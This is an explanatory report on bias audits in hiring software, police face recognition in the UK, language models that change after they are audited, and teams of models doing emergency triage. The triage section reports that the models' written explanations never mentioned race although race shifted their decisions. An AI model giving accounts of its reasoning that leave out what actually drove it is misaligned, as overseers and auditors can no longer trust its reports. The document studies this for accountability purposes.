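If four positions each rejected applicants independently at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% of people who applied to all four would be rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of people who applied to four positions received no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten, 4% received none, compared with about 0.02% expected from the average rate. That 4% is only about 21 people, because 522 people applied to exactly ten positions. The researchers based their own comparison on each position's actual rejection rate, and found that the observed rate was higher than chance for every number of applications. About 84% of applicants applied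 once.

As a check, the researchers made the same calculation for the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which covered 83,000 applications to 108 companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected everywhere they applied was close to what chance would produce. The researchers conclude that the excess at pymetrics may be specific to screening by a single vendor.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline, Rose and Walters deliberately made their fictional applicants equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for all employers to reject. Real applicants differ in ability, so independent recruiters would also tend to reject the same weak ones. The excess at pymetrics could come from the shared vendor, from real differences between people, or from both. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. To isolate the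 vendor's effect, someone would have to follow real people through screening by several unrelated vendors.

The researchers could, however, check whether anyone would be rejected by all the models. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and had pymetrics run their stored results through 495 models, which produced usable output for 939 applicants. Each of them received at least 52 recommendations. People who were rejected everywhere they applied had therefore chosen the wrong positions for their results, but they had no way of knowing which were right. The researchers also simulated people who applied more widely, to positions that shared applicants with the ones they had chosen. These people needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had been independent.

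### Whether one vendor shuts more people out

Kathleen Creel, one of the study's authors, has argued elsewhere that people excluded everywhere by a shared algorithm could reasonably object to its use if an alternative that is easy to adopt would exclude fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing an algorithm does not necessarily leave more people without work. If there are 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten will miss out however employers choose.

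Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person in turn. If both firms use the same randomly chosen ranking, C is left without a job when ranked last, which happens in two of the six possible rankings, or a third of the time. If each firm has its own random ranking, C misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, which is also a third. Even when the firms share a ranking, the second can hire someone the first rejected, because the first firm has already hired its favourite.

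Creel is concerned with who gets past the first screening, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt that passing it is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. They compare an applicant who is screened out to a sports team that misses the playoffs, which still had a chance at the title when the season began. They also question whether a shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture of algorithms to exclude an entire racial group. It is if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom. If none does, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a mixture still might.

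The argument about jobs is sound, but it doesn't contradict the pymetrics results, which concern recommendations. pymetrics used a fixed cut-off score, so the number of people who passed could vary even when the number of jobs did not. Its models may have kept more people from ever reaching a recruiter without raising unemployment. The example also covers only one round of hiring. Over several rounds, it matters whether the same people keep being rejected, since long unemployment harms health and makes later interviews less likely.

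Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that different algorithms can correct one another's mistakes. They also think a shared algorithm may make discrimination easier to find, because one system produces all the outcomes. In the pymetrics study, for example, the researchers could follow applicants across 156 employers because one company held all the records, but they needed that company's agreement.

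### What New York City's yearly audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring and promotion tools for bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that they use such a tool. According to *§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

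For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the selections were correct. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the rules also leave open whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead calculates the share of each group above the median score. Few employers interview half their applicants, and the gap between groups may be wider at the threshold they use. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves of the same width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. At the median, the impact ratio is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10%, the ratio is 0.70.

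The law sets no minimum impact ratio. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply.

The guidance also allows auditors to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they use it for different types of positions. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. The worked example in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, from the same city rules, combines applicants to multiple employers in a single table. The table shows a selection rate of 52% for white applicants and 44% for Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84, without any breakdown by employer or job.

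That example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much such omissions could change the impact ratio by assuming that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 out of 640, or 27%, and the impact ratio would be 0.51. If the tool had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27. Neither extreme is likely, but the published ratio of 0.84 does not reflect this uncertainty. An auditor could narrow the range by also reporting the selection rate of people whose race is unknown. The city does not allow auditors to infer race from other information.

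### Whether such an audit would have caught the pattern

An audit of pymetrics' pooled results would not have shown the differences between jobs. The impact ratio for Black applicants would have been 0.90, and the required breakdown by race and sex would not have helped, since the pooled ratios were 0.91 for Black women and 0.89 for Black men. These figures come from applications made before the city enforced the law, mostly for jobs elsewhere, but the calculation would be the same.

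The city's guidance permits pooling data only for "the same" tool, but doesn't say whether the tool is the vendor's platform or the individual model. Pymetrics trained many different models. If each model is a separate tool, as the city might argue, an auditor could not combine data from all of them, but could still combine data from every position and employer that used one model. An employer that audited only its own data would still face the problem on a smaller scale, because the employers in the study had about 11 positions each and the law does not require separate results for each position.

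An auditor could go beyond the minimum and report results for every position. This would have exposed the pattern if enough applicants had stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact this way. Small employers would often have too few applicants, so vendors are better placed to run the tests and report which positions had too little data. The results would apply to game-based screening and may not carry over to software that reads résumés or to language models that rate company founders.

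### Few audits and weak enforcement

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. They could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software meets the law's definition. Of the impact ratios in the reports they found, 96% were above 0.8, but this may reflect which employers publish more than it reflects hiring software in general. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers suspect that companies withhold unfavourable audits, since lawyers may consider breaking the law less risky than publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing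 regime.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports, though they think they probably missed some. At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. That is compatible with the earlier 96%, because a single audit contains many ratios. The larger problem was that it was often unclear what the audits described. The researchers could not identify the job in 62% of them. In many audits with pooled data, they could not tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the results, and several employers appeared to have posted figures from the same analysis.

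About 83% of the audits were missing race or sex data for some applicants. Under Gerchick and colleagues' worst-case assumption about these applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the milder assumption that they were distributed like everyone else, the figure was 28%. A few audits used no real applicants, which the law permits when there are too few real records. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually show little difference between groups, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

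In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

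The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, which Timko and Schmidt wrote for a consulting firm that conducts these audits. The department promised to handle complaints better, review audits more closely and make more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

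Complaints are a particularly poor way to detect the pattern in the pymetrics data. A rejected applicant can't see how often the software recommended other people for the same job. Even someone who had read the published audit would have seen a pooled ratio of 0.90 and had little reason to complain.

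## Police face searches in the United Kingdom

People whose photographs come up by mistake in a police face search may never find out, even if an officer considered them as suspects. Police forces in the United Kingdom run about 25,000 of these searches a month on the Police National Database (PND), an intelligence system they share. In September 2024, police chiefs learned that its face recognition software produced more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. They ordered a stricter setting, then dropped it a month later because it gave investigators fewer leads. The public did not hear about the bias until December 2025.

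### From a photograph to a suspect

A search starts with a picture of an unknown person, the probe image, which may come from CCTV, a doorbell camera, a phone or social media. Software compares it with about 19 million photographs that police took of people in custody, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry. The software scores each photograph for similarity and returns the best matches as a candidate list. Two settings control the list: its maximum length and the threshold, the minimum score a photograph needs to appear on it.

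A trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe image by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and looks for other evidence. Police call this retrospective face recognition, to distinguish it from live cameras that check passers-by against a watchlist.

The software can make two kinds of mistake. When the person in the probe image is in the database, it may leave that person off the list, which is a missed match. When the person is not in the database, every candidate it returns is somebody else. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) measures the second kind of mistake:

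*FPIR = searches that return a candidate above the threshold ÷ all searches for people who are not in the database*

FPIR resembles the false positive rate defined earlier, but it counts searches instead of people. The person at risk is the one in the database whose photograph comes up, not the one in the probe image. Most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe image, so a high FPIR in searches for Black women mainly puts other Black women under suspicion.

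### The laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned a test from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, the software that the Police National Database (PND) uses. NPL used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, including 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 White people. It placed one picture of each person among about 180,000 real custody photographs, which were divided evenly between men and women of the three ethnic groups.

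The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was in this database and 3,914 for people whose picture it had removed. It therefore knew the right answer to every search, unlike Amsterdam, which had to rely on its investigators' conclusions. With no threshold, the correct person came first in 3,510 of the 3,513. The results at different thresholds were as follows.

| Threshold | Missed matches | FPIR, all | FPIR, White | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
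|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 1.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was only 0.4% for Black men and 0.1% for White women. Reporting results only by ethnicity (5.5% for Black people) or by sex (3.8% for women) would have hidden how badly the software did with Black women. The FPIR was also higher for people aged 21 to 29 (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

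The size of these gaps is uncertain. The 9.9% comes from photographs of 60 women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. The 0.04% for White people has a standard error of the same size, as it would if it came from a single false match. Ratios such as "100 times more often" are therefore very imprecise, but chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

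### What a threshold trades

Raising the match threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 eliminated every false match in the test but increased missed matches from 1.0% to 8.1%. The miss rate at 0.90 also varied by ethnicity, from 13.1% for Black people to 8.7% for White people and 2.1% for Asian people. A missed match leaves a suspect unidentified, which harms victims and the public, whereas a false match can send police to an innocent person's home.

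The number of people wrongly returned from each group also depends on whom the police search for. The laboratory recalculated its results at a threshold of 0.70 as if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as people arrested in England and Wales. White men would be 69% of the people searched for but 29% of the false top candidates. Asian men would be 7% of the people searched for and 27% of the false top candidates. For Black women, the shares would be 1% and 9%. These shares would differ in the real database, which does not hold equal numbers of each group.

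The real database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, and each extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If every comparison carried the same small, independent risk, the FPIR of 0.2% at a threshold of 0.85 would become

*1 − (1 − 0.002)^(19,000,000 ÷ 180,000) ≈ 19%*

The true increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to cluster around certain faces, but it could still be large. The laboratory's percentages are good evidence of a difference between groups, but they don't reliably estimate how often the PND returns the wrong person.

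### The threshold goes up and comes down again

The first warnings came before the laboratory's test. Police upgraded the PND's search software in 2021. Home Office tests the next year found that it returned seven times as many correct matches as before, but also that it produced more false positives for women than for men and uneven results across racial groups. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, an investigation by Wilding and Boffey for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, draws on internal police documents to report this history.

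After police chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024, the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold. The documents record that this greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that a useful tactic now gave "results of limited benefit", and the council reversed its decision the following month.

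The forces were counting leads, but a lead's value depends on whether it points to the right person. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost about 7% of true matches. If the same were true of police images, most of the lost leads would have been false. But images from real crimes are often dark or blurred, which lowers the scores of true matches too, so the stricter setting may have hidden many real suspects. The council could have checked a random sample of the lost leads to see how many identified the right person. Wilding and Boffey do not report any such check.

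The Home Office and the council refused to tell the journalists which threshold police now use. The Home Office wrote in its summary that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds a person who is in the database in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, which suggests that police use a threshold in that range. The differences between groups are large at those thresholds. The Home Office described the bias as occurring "in a limited set of circumstances".

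Police kept the lower threshold while under pressure to search more. In 2025 His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects forces in England and Wales, urged them to "fully exploit" retrospective searches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate wanted a rule requiring officers to search the available images before closing any investigation.

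The Home Office published the laboratory's report on 4 December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had learned of the bias only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing", since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. A regulator that hasn't been told about a bias won't know to ask why a force has changed its threshold.

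### How far human review protects people

The Home Office and the police mainly cite human review in their defence. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both look at any match, and police must find other evidence before they act on it. These safeguards existed before the test, and police reissued the training and guidance after it. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from PND face searches by November 2025.

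Human review presumably stops some mistakes, but nobody has published how many. The laboratory tested only the software, not the operators who review its matches. The operators' task is also difficult, because the software has searched millions of faces and picked the people who look most like the suspect. If operators reject the same proportion of false matches in every group, review reduces the number of innocent people under suspicion but leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. In the hiring experiments described earlier, reviewers passed on most of the bias in the recommendations they saw, which is another reason to doubt how much review helps.

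To measure this directly, the Home Office could add searches for volunteers who are not in the database to operators' normal work, without telling operators which searches are tests, and count how often they confirm a match for each group.

The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't cover people whom officers questioned, visited or investigated without arresting them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* reports that the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee local forces, accepted that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case but said this was "more by luck than design".

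### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's other response is a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of this algorithm on the same photographs. Pictures of the same person scored at least 3,981, and pictures of different people scored at most 3,051, so any threshold between those two scores gave no errors for any group.

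The new algorithm's error rates were also more even across demographic groups at settings where it did make mistakes. The two algorithms score on different scales, so the fairest comparison is between thresholds with a similar overall false positive identification rate (FPIR).

| | All | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec 5.5, threshold 0.80 | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
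| Idemia, threshold 2,212 | 2.0% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% |

The differences in the Idemia row were not statistically significant. The test results are strong evidence that the new algorithm is better, but the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) went further, describing it as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test included only 60 Black women, so finding no false matches among them is compatible with a false match rate of up to about 5% for Black women, by the same reasoning as for the small Utah pilot.

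The photographs were also easier to match than many that police use. They were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and none came from CCTV. Poor images would lower the scores of true matches, and a database of 19 million faces would contain closer lookalikes, so the gap between 3,051 and 3,981 could shrink or vanish. Police would then have to choose again between more missed matches and more false ones. At a threshold high enough to miss 5% of true matches, the new algorithm missed 9.8% for Black women and 4.0% for White men.

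The new algorithm is not yet in general use by police. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests in early 2026, and Wilding and Boffey reported that it expected the algorithm to be in operation during 2026. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced that forces could begin to roll it out from 2027.

Upgrading the old software might have reduced the bias sooner. The PND was running version 5.5 when Cognitec was already selling 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Cognitec says that its upgrades since 5.5 have greatly reduced the bias. The laboratory could have tested this claim by running the newer version on the photographs it already had.

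### Inspectors and a planned watchdog

When the Home Office published the test results, it also asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, lists the main findings. Officers sometimes relied on a possible match without enough further checks. Forces did not always record their searches, and they kept custody photographs they should have deleted. The inspectors also found that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

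These findings weaken the defence based on human review, which depends on officers making the further checks. The gaps in the records also make the lack of reported wrongful arrests weaker evidence that none happened, because nobody can trace a mistaken suspicion to a search that an officer did not log.

Police made 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 14% under the stricter threshold in 2024 and 56% before it. The figures may not cover exactly the same systems, but they suggest that police did not return to the stricter threshold after the bias became public.

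The ICO also audited how five forces handle the data and made 107 recommendations, which the forces accepted in full or in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. In *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, Muncaster (2026) reports that compliance was lower for retrospective searches than for live face recognition. One reason may be that live cameras attract public attention that a search at a desk does not.

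The government plans to create an independent watchdog for police use of such technology. It also wants independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a legal code of practice that every force must follow. In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. The government still has to pass the law.

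The plan would address the ICO's complaint only if it required police to report test results to the ICO promptly. The plan would also need to cover changes to settings. Police used the same algorithm throughout the autumn of 2024, and only the threshold changed, but that change largely determined how many innocent people came up in searches. A rule that requires a new test only when police buy new software would have missed it. Any change of threshold should therefore be a re-audit trigger, an event fixed in advance that requires new tests.

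### A public test that never closes

The NPL's report covered a single test of one version, and the public saw it more than a year after police chiefs did. In the United States, the standards institute NIST runs a permanent testing programme, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers can submit an algorithm at any time. NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen and publishes the results, including error rates by group. It also tests new versions that companies submit, so anyone can compare them with earlier ones and with competitors' algorithms.

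NIST has found that false positive rates can differ between groups by a factor of ten or even a hundred (CaraComp, *Facial Recognition Bias*, 2026). The leading algorithms changed order in NIST's September 2026 results, but the differences between groups remained (Singal, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, 2026).

CaraComp also cites a figure from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The top-performing system of March 2025 produced 358 false positives among West African women over 65 for every one among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The figure compares two extremes, so it exaggerates the difference most people would experience. It also doesn't show how common the errors are, since both rates could be tiny.

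Even a tiny false match rate matters in a large database. The September results come from one-to-one tests, in which the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. A false match rate of one in a million would cause little trouble there, but a PND search compares one face with 19 million others, so the same rate would produce about 19 false matches per search on average. NIST also tests one-to-many searches, and those results are a better guide for police.

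A test of submitted algorithms cannot show how well a police force uses one. NIST tests the version a company submits, but a force may run an older one, as the PND did, and it chooses its own threshold and supplies its own images. In Scotland, reviewers found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs taken between 2019 and 2024 were too poor for face matching. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* links the 2% match rate to these photographs. In the NPL's test, the software found the right person in more than 99.9% of searches when the photographs were good and the person was known to be in the database.

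Above all, laboratory tests cannot measure what officers do with a candidate list. To learn how often these searches put the wrong person under suspicion, forces would have to record, for every search, the threshold, the software version, the operator's decision, and whether the investigation later confirmed or ruled out the match. They would also need to hear from people they had wrongly matched, because the records would omit any mistakes that officers never discovered.

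## Language models that change after they are audited

The police database ran a known version of its face recognition software, so the laboratory could test exactly that version. By contrast, an organisation that rents a language model sends each file to a provider such as OpenAI or Google and asks for a model by name, but the provider can change or withdraw the model behind that name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four such models for bias in September 2025. A year later, only one was still available under the same name through the same service, and its preferences had shifted.

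### Two files that differ in one detail

Researchers usually test language models for bias with a paired test, in which they give the model two files that are identical except for a detail that signals a group, such as the applicant's name, and compare its answers. The method comes from field experiments on hiring, like the one with made-up résumés described earlier. Because a model's answers to the same file can vary, testers repeat each pair many times and compare averages.

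A paired test needs no label, because two files that describe the same person should get the same answer, whatever the right answer is. If the answers differ by more than chance, the changed detail caused the difference, because real differences between groups, such as in rates of illness, can't explain it.

The test misses bias that works through the rest of the file. Suppose a model shortlists 70% of applicants without a career gap and 30% of those with one, and ignores names completely. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have a career gap, the model shortlists 62% of group A and 46% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule, yet swapping the names changes nothing. In general,

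*gap between groups = effect of the changed detail + effect of other differences between the files*

and a paired test measures only the first part. It also can't show whether either answer was right.

The detail used to signal a person's group also matters. A group word, as in "a 47-year-old Black male", is unambiguous, but many real files don't contain one. A name is more realistic, but it may also suggest a person's age or social class, and a model may not associate it with the group the tester intended. Dialect is harder still, because rewriting a text in another dialect changes many words at once and perhaps some of the meaning. Speech is easier to test, since different people can read the same sentences aloud. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that speech recognition consistently works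 less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Raman, Shen and colleagues warn that if courts use such software, its mistakes could enter the official record and affect later decisions.

### The same name a year later

Facchini asked language models to act as investors. Each model read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros to commit. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, pronouns and university. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins (White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish and Roma). Half the profiles named an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology).

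This gives 216 profiles. Each model judged every profile 25 times, so each run took 5,400 calls (requests to the model). Facchini ran four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026, all with the same pitch for an AI tool for learning languages. In October 2026, six models judged that pitch and five new pitches. The three rounds covered 13 months, five providers and 248,400 calls.

Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was available under the same name in all three rounds. The table shows how much more it invested in one group than in another, measured in standard deviations (*d*). A negative number means it invested less.

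| GPT-4.1's preference | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women over men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over White American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese over White American names | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish over White American names | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx over White American names | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
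| Roma over White American names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese over US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The preference for elite universities shrank by about a fifth, and the preference for French names disappeared. The prompts were exactly the same, so the change must have come from OpenAI's side, but Facchini could not establish the cause. OpenAI says in its documentation that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. The 2025 responses also don't include the name of the model that produced them, so Facchini had to rely on the stored program code to show that it was GPT-4.1.

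These figures are less certain than the number of calls suggests. Each origin has only six names, and anything peculiar about a name affects all 150 of its calls. After Facchini allowed for this and for testing nine preferences at once, no single change was statistically significant, although the nine changes taken together were (*p* = 0.005). This is fairly good evidence that the model's preferences changed, but weak evidence about which ones.

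The preference for elite universities changed more in five weeks in two newer models than it did in a year in GPT-4.1. It rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and fell from 0.34 to 0.17 in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In GPT-5.6 Sol it had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run, which Facchini attributes to the model being unstable rather than to a change by OpenAI. An auditor should therefore run the test on several days before treating a later difference as drift. Facchini repeated each run only once, which is not enough to show how much a model normally varies.

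### What the newer models kept

Every provider in the first round was offering a newer model by September 2026. All the models still favoured founders from elite universities, but by different amounts.

| Provider | Effect (*d*), 2025 model | Effect (*d*), 2026 model | Average gap, 2025 model | Average gap, 2026 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 | 0.34 | €16,950 | €24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | €32,141 | €21,051 |
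| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | €24,084 | €19,691 |

The two measures give different results for OpenAI and Mistral. Mistral's newer model has more than twice the bias of the old one in standard deviations, but a smaller bias in euros. This is because *d* divides the gap by the spread of all the amounts, and the newer model's amounts varied much less (a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000). A founder who loses money because of the bias will care about the gap in euros. Of the four changes in this preference, only DeepSeek's remained statistically significant after correction for all the comparisons between old and new models.

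DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much money founders received to whether they received any. The 2025 model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who were funded, the gap in amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by about two-thirds.

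Facchini concludes that the bias is common to language models as a class, but that an audit result applies only to one model on one date. The evidence that the bias is common to the class is strong for education. The models favoured elite universities in all 16 runs with the original pitch, and in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch in October. All three exceptions came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The models also favoured women in all 16 runs.

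Extending this conclusion to ethnic origin would be risky, because GPT-4.1's preference for French names did not last a year. Facchini does not call the preference for elite degrees unfair, because an elite degree is not a protected trait and investors might have good reasons to value one. The study had no human baseline. The nearest comparison is a field experiment Facchini cites, in which human investors showed slightly more interest in female and Asian founders, so the models may have amplified an existing preference for women rather than created one.

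### How much warning providers give

Facchini also read the public documentation and contracts of the five providers and of Together AI, the company that hosted the DeepSeek models.

| Company | Notice it promises before retiring a standard model | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | Announced GPT-4.1's shutdown 3 months ahead |
| Mistral | 6 months | Gave 3 months' notice for its 2025 model |
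| Google | None stated | Gave 3½ months' notice for its 2025 model |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Has not retired the model tested |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Removed DeepSeek's 2025 model in May 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason. None of the contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and the companies can edit the promises in their documentation at any time.

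A company can also replace a model without changing the name customers use to request it. On 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing Gemini 3.7 Flash, Google began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in an online list of changes, but the model's responses did not indicate it. A customer who audited Gemini 3.7 Flash on its release day and then yearly, as New York City requires for hiring tools, would have relied on an outdated result for the remaining ten months before the next audit.

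Auditing on a fixed yearly date is therefore a poor rule for rented models. Facchini proposes tying new audits to events such as a retirement notice or a redirect. This works only for changes the provider announces, so organisations should also repeat a short test on a schedule. The October run of Claude with the original pitch took just over an hour for all 5,400 calls, so time is not much of an obstacle. An organisation can avoid the problem by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The organisation then decides when the model changes, but also has to maintain it.

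### Teams of models in emergency triage

Some developers combine several copies of a model into a team that discusses a case before deciding, hoping the copies will correct one another's mistakes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, tested whether discussion also corrects bias. They turned 120 real emergency department records into short patient descriptions and wrote versions of each that differed only in the patient's race. The main comparison was between Black and White patients.

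Each team consisted of five copies of one model. The copies first judged the patient independently. Then, in each of two rounds, they read one another's decisions and could revise their own. A final step combined the five answers. Wang and colleagues used five models and four layouts: one in which every copy read all the others, a ring, a chain, and a hub with four spokes. They ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

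All 20 gave Black patients more urgent triage on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level on a five-level scale. In one typical set-up, the team gave the two versions different levels in 29 of 360 pairs, and rated the Black patient more urgent in 23 of those. This is the opposite of the bias in the care-management algorithm described earlier, which ranked Black patients below equally ill white patients. Wang and colleagues still regard it as harmful, because a patient's place in the queue should not depend on a racial label, and sending some patients ahead without a medical reason makes others wait.

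The next table gives the average gap over the four layouts. The first column is calculated from the results for each set-up.

| Model | Before discussion | Team's decision | Decision when told to set aside stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.061 |
| Mistral | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| MedGemma | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.078 |
| Llama | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.076 |
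| Average | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.071 |

Discussion made no difference on average. The gap grew in 12 set-ups, shrank in seven and stayed the same in one. Wang and colleagues emphasise that every model had at least one layout in which the gap grew or failed to shrink, but much of this could be chance. The layout can't affect the first answers, which the copies give before they communicate, yet the gap in Mistral's first answers ranged from 0.022 to 0.086 across the four layouts. Most of the changes during discussion were smaller than that spread. The study is good evidence that teams do not remove a bias their members share, but weaker evidence that they amplify it.

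### Why ordinary checks missed it

A paired test of each model alone would have found the racial gap, since it was there before any discussion. Checks that look at one version of a patient at a time failed to find it. Comparing accuracy by race showed little, because the average error for Black and White versions, measured against the urgency levels in the hospital's records, differed by at most 0.034 of a level. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. Wang and colleagues collected 1,983 explanations from two of the models, all for pairs where the team's triage differed by race, and none mentioned race.

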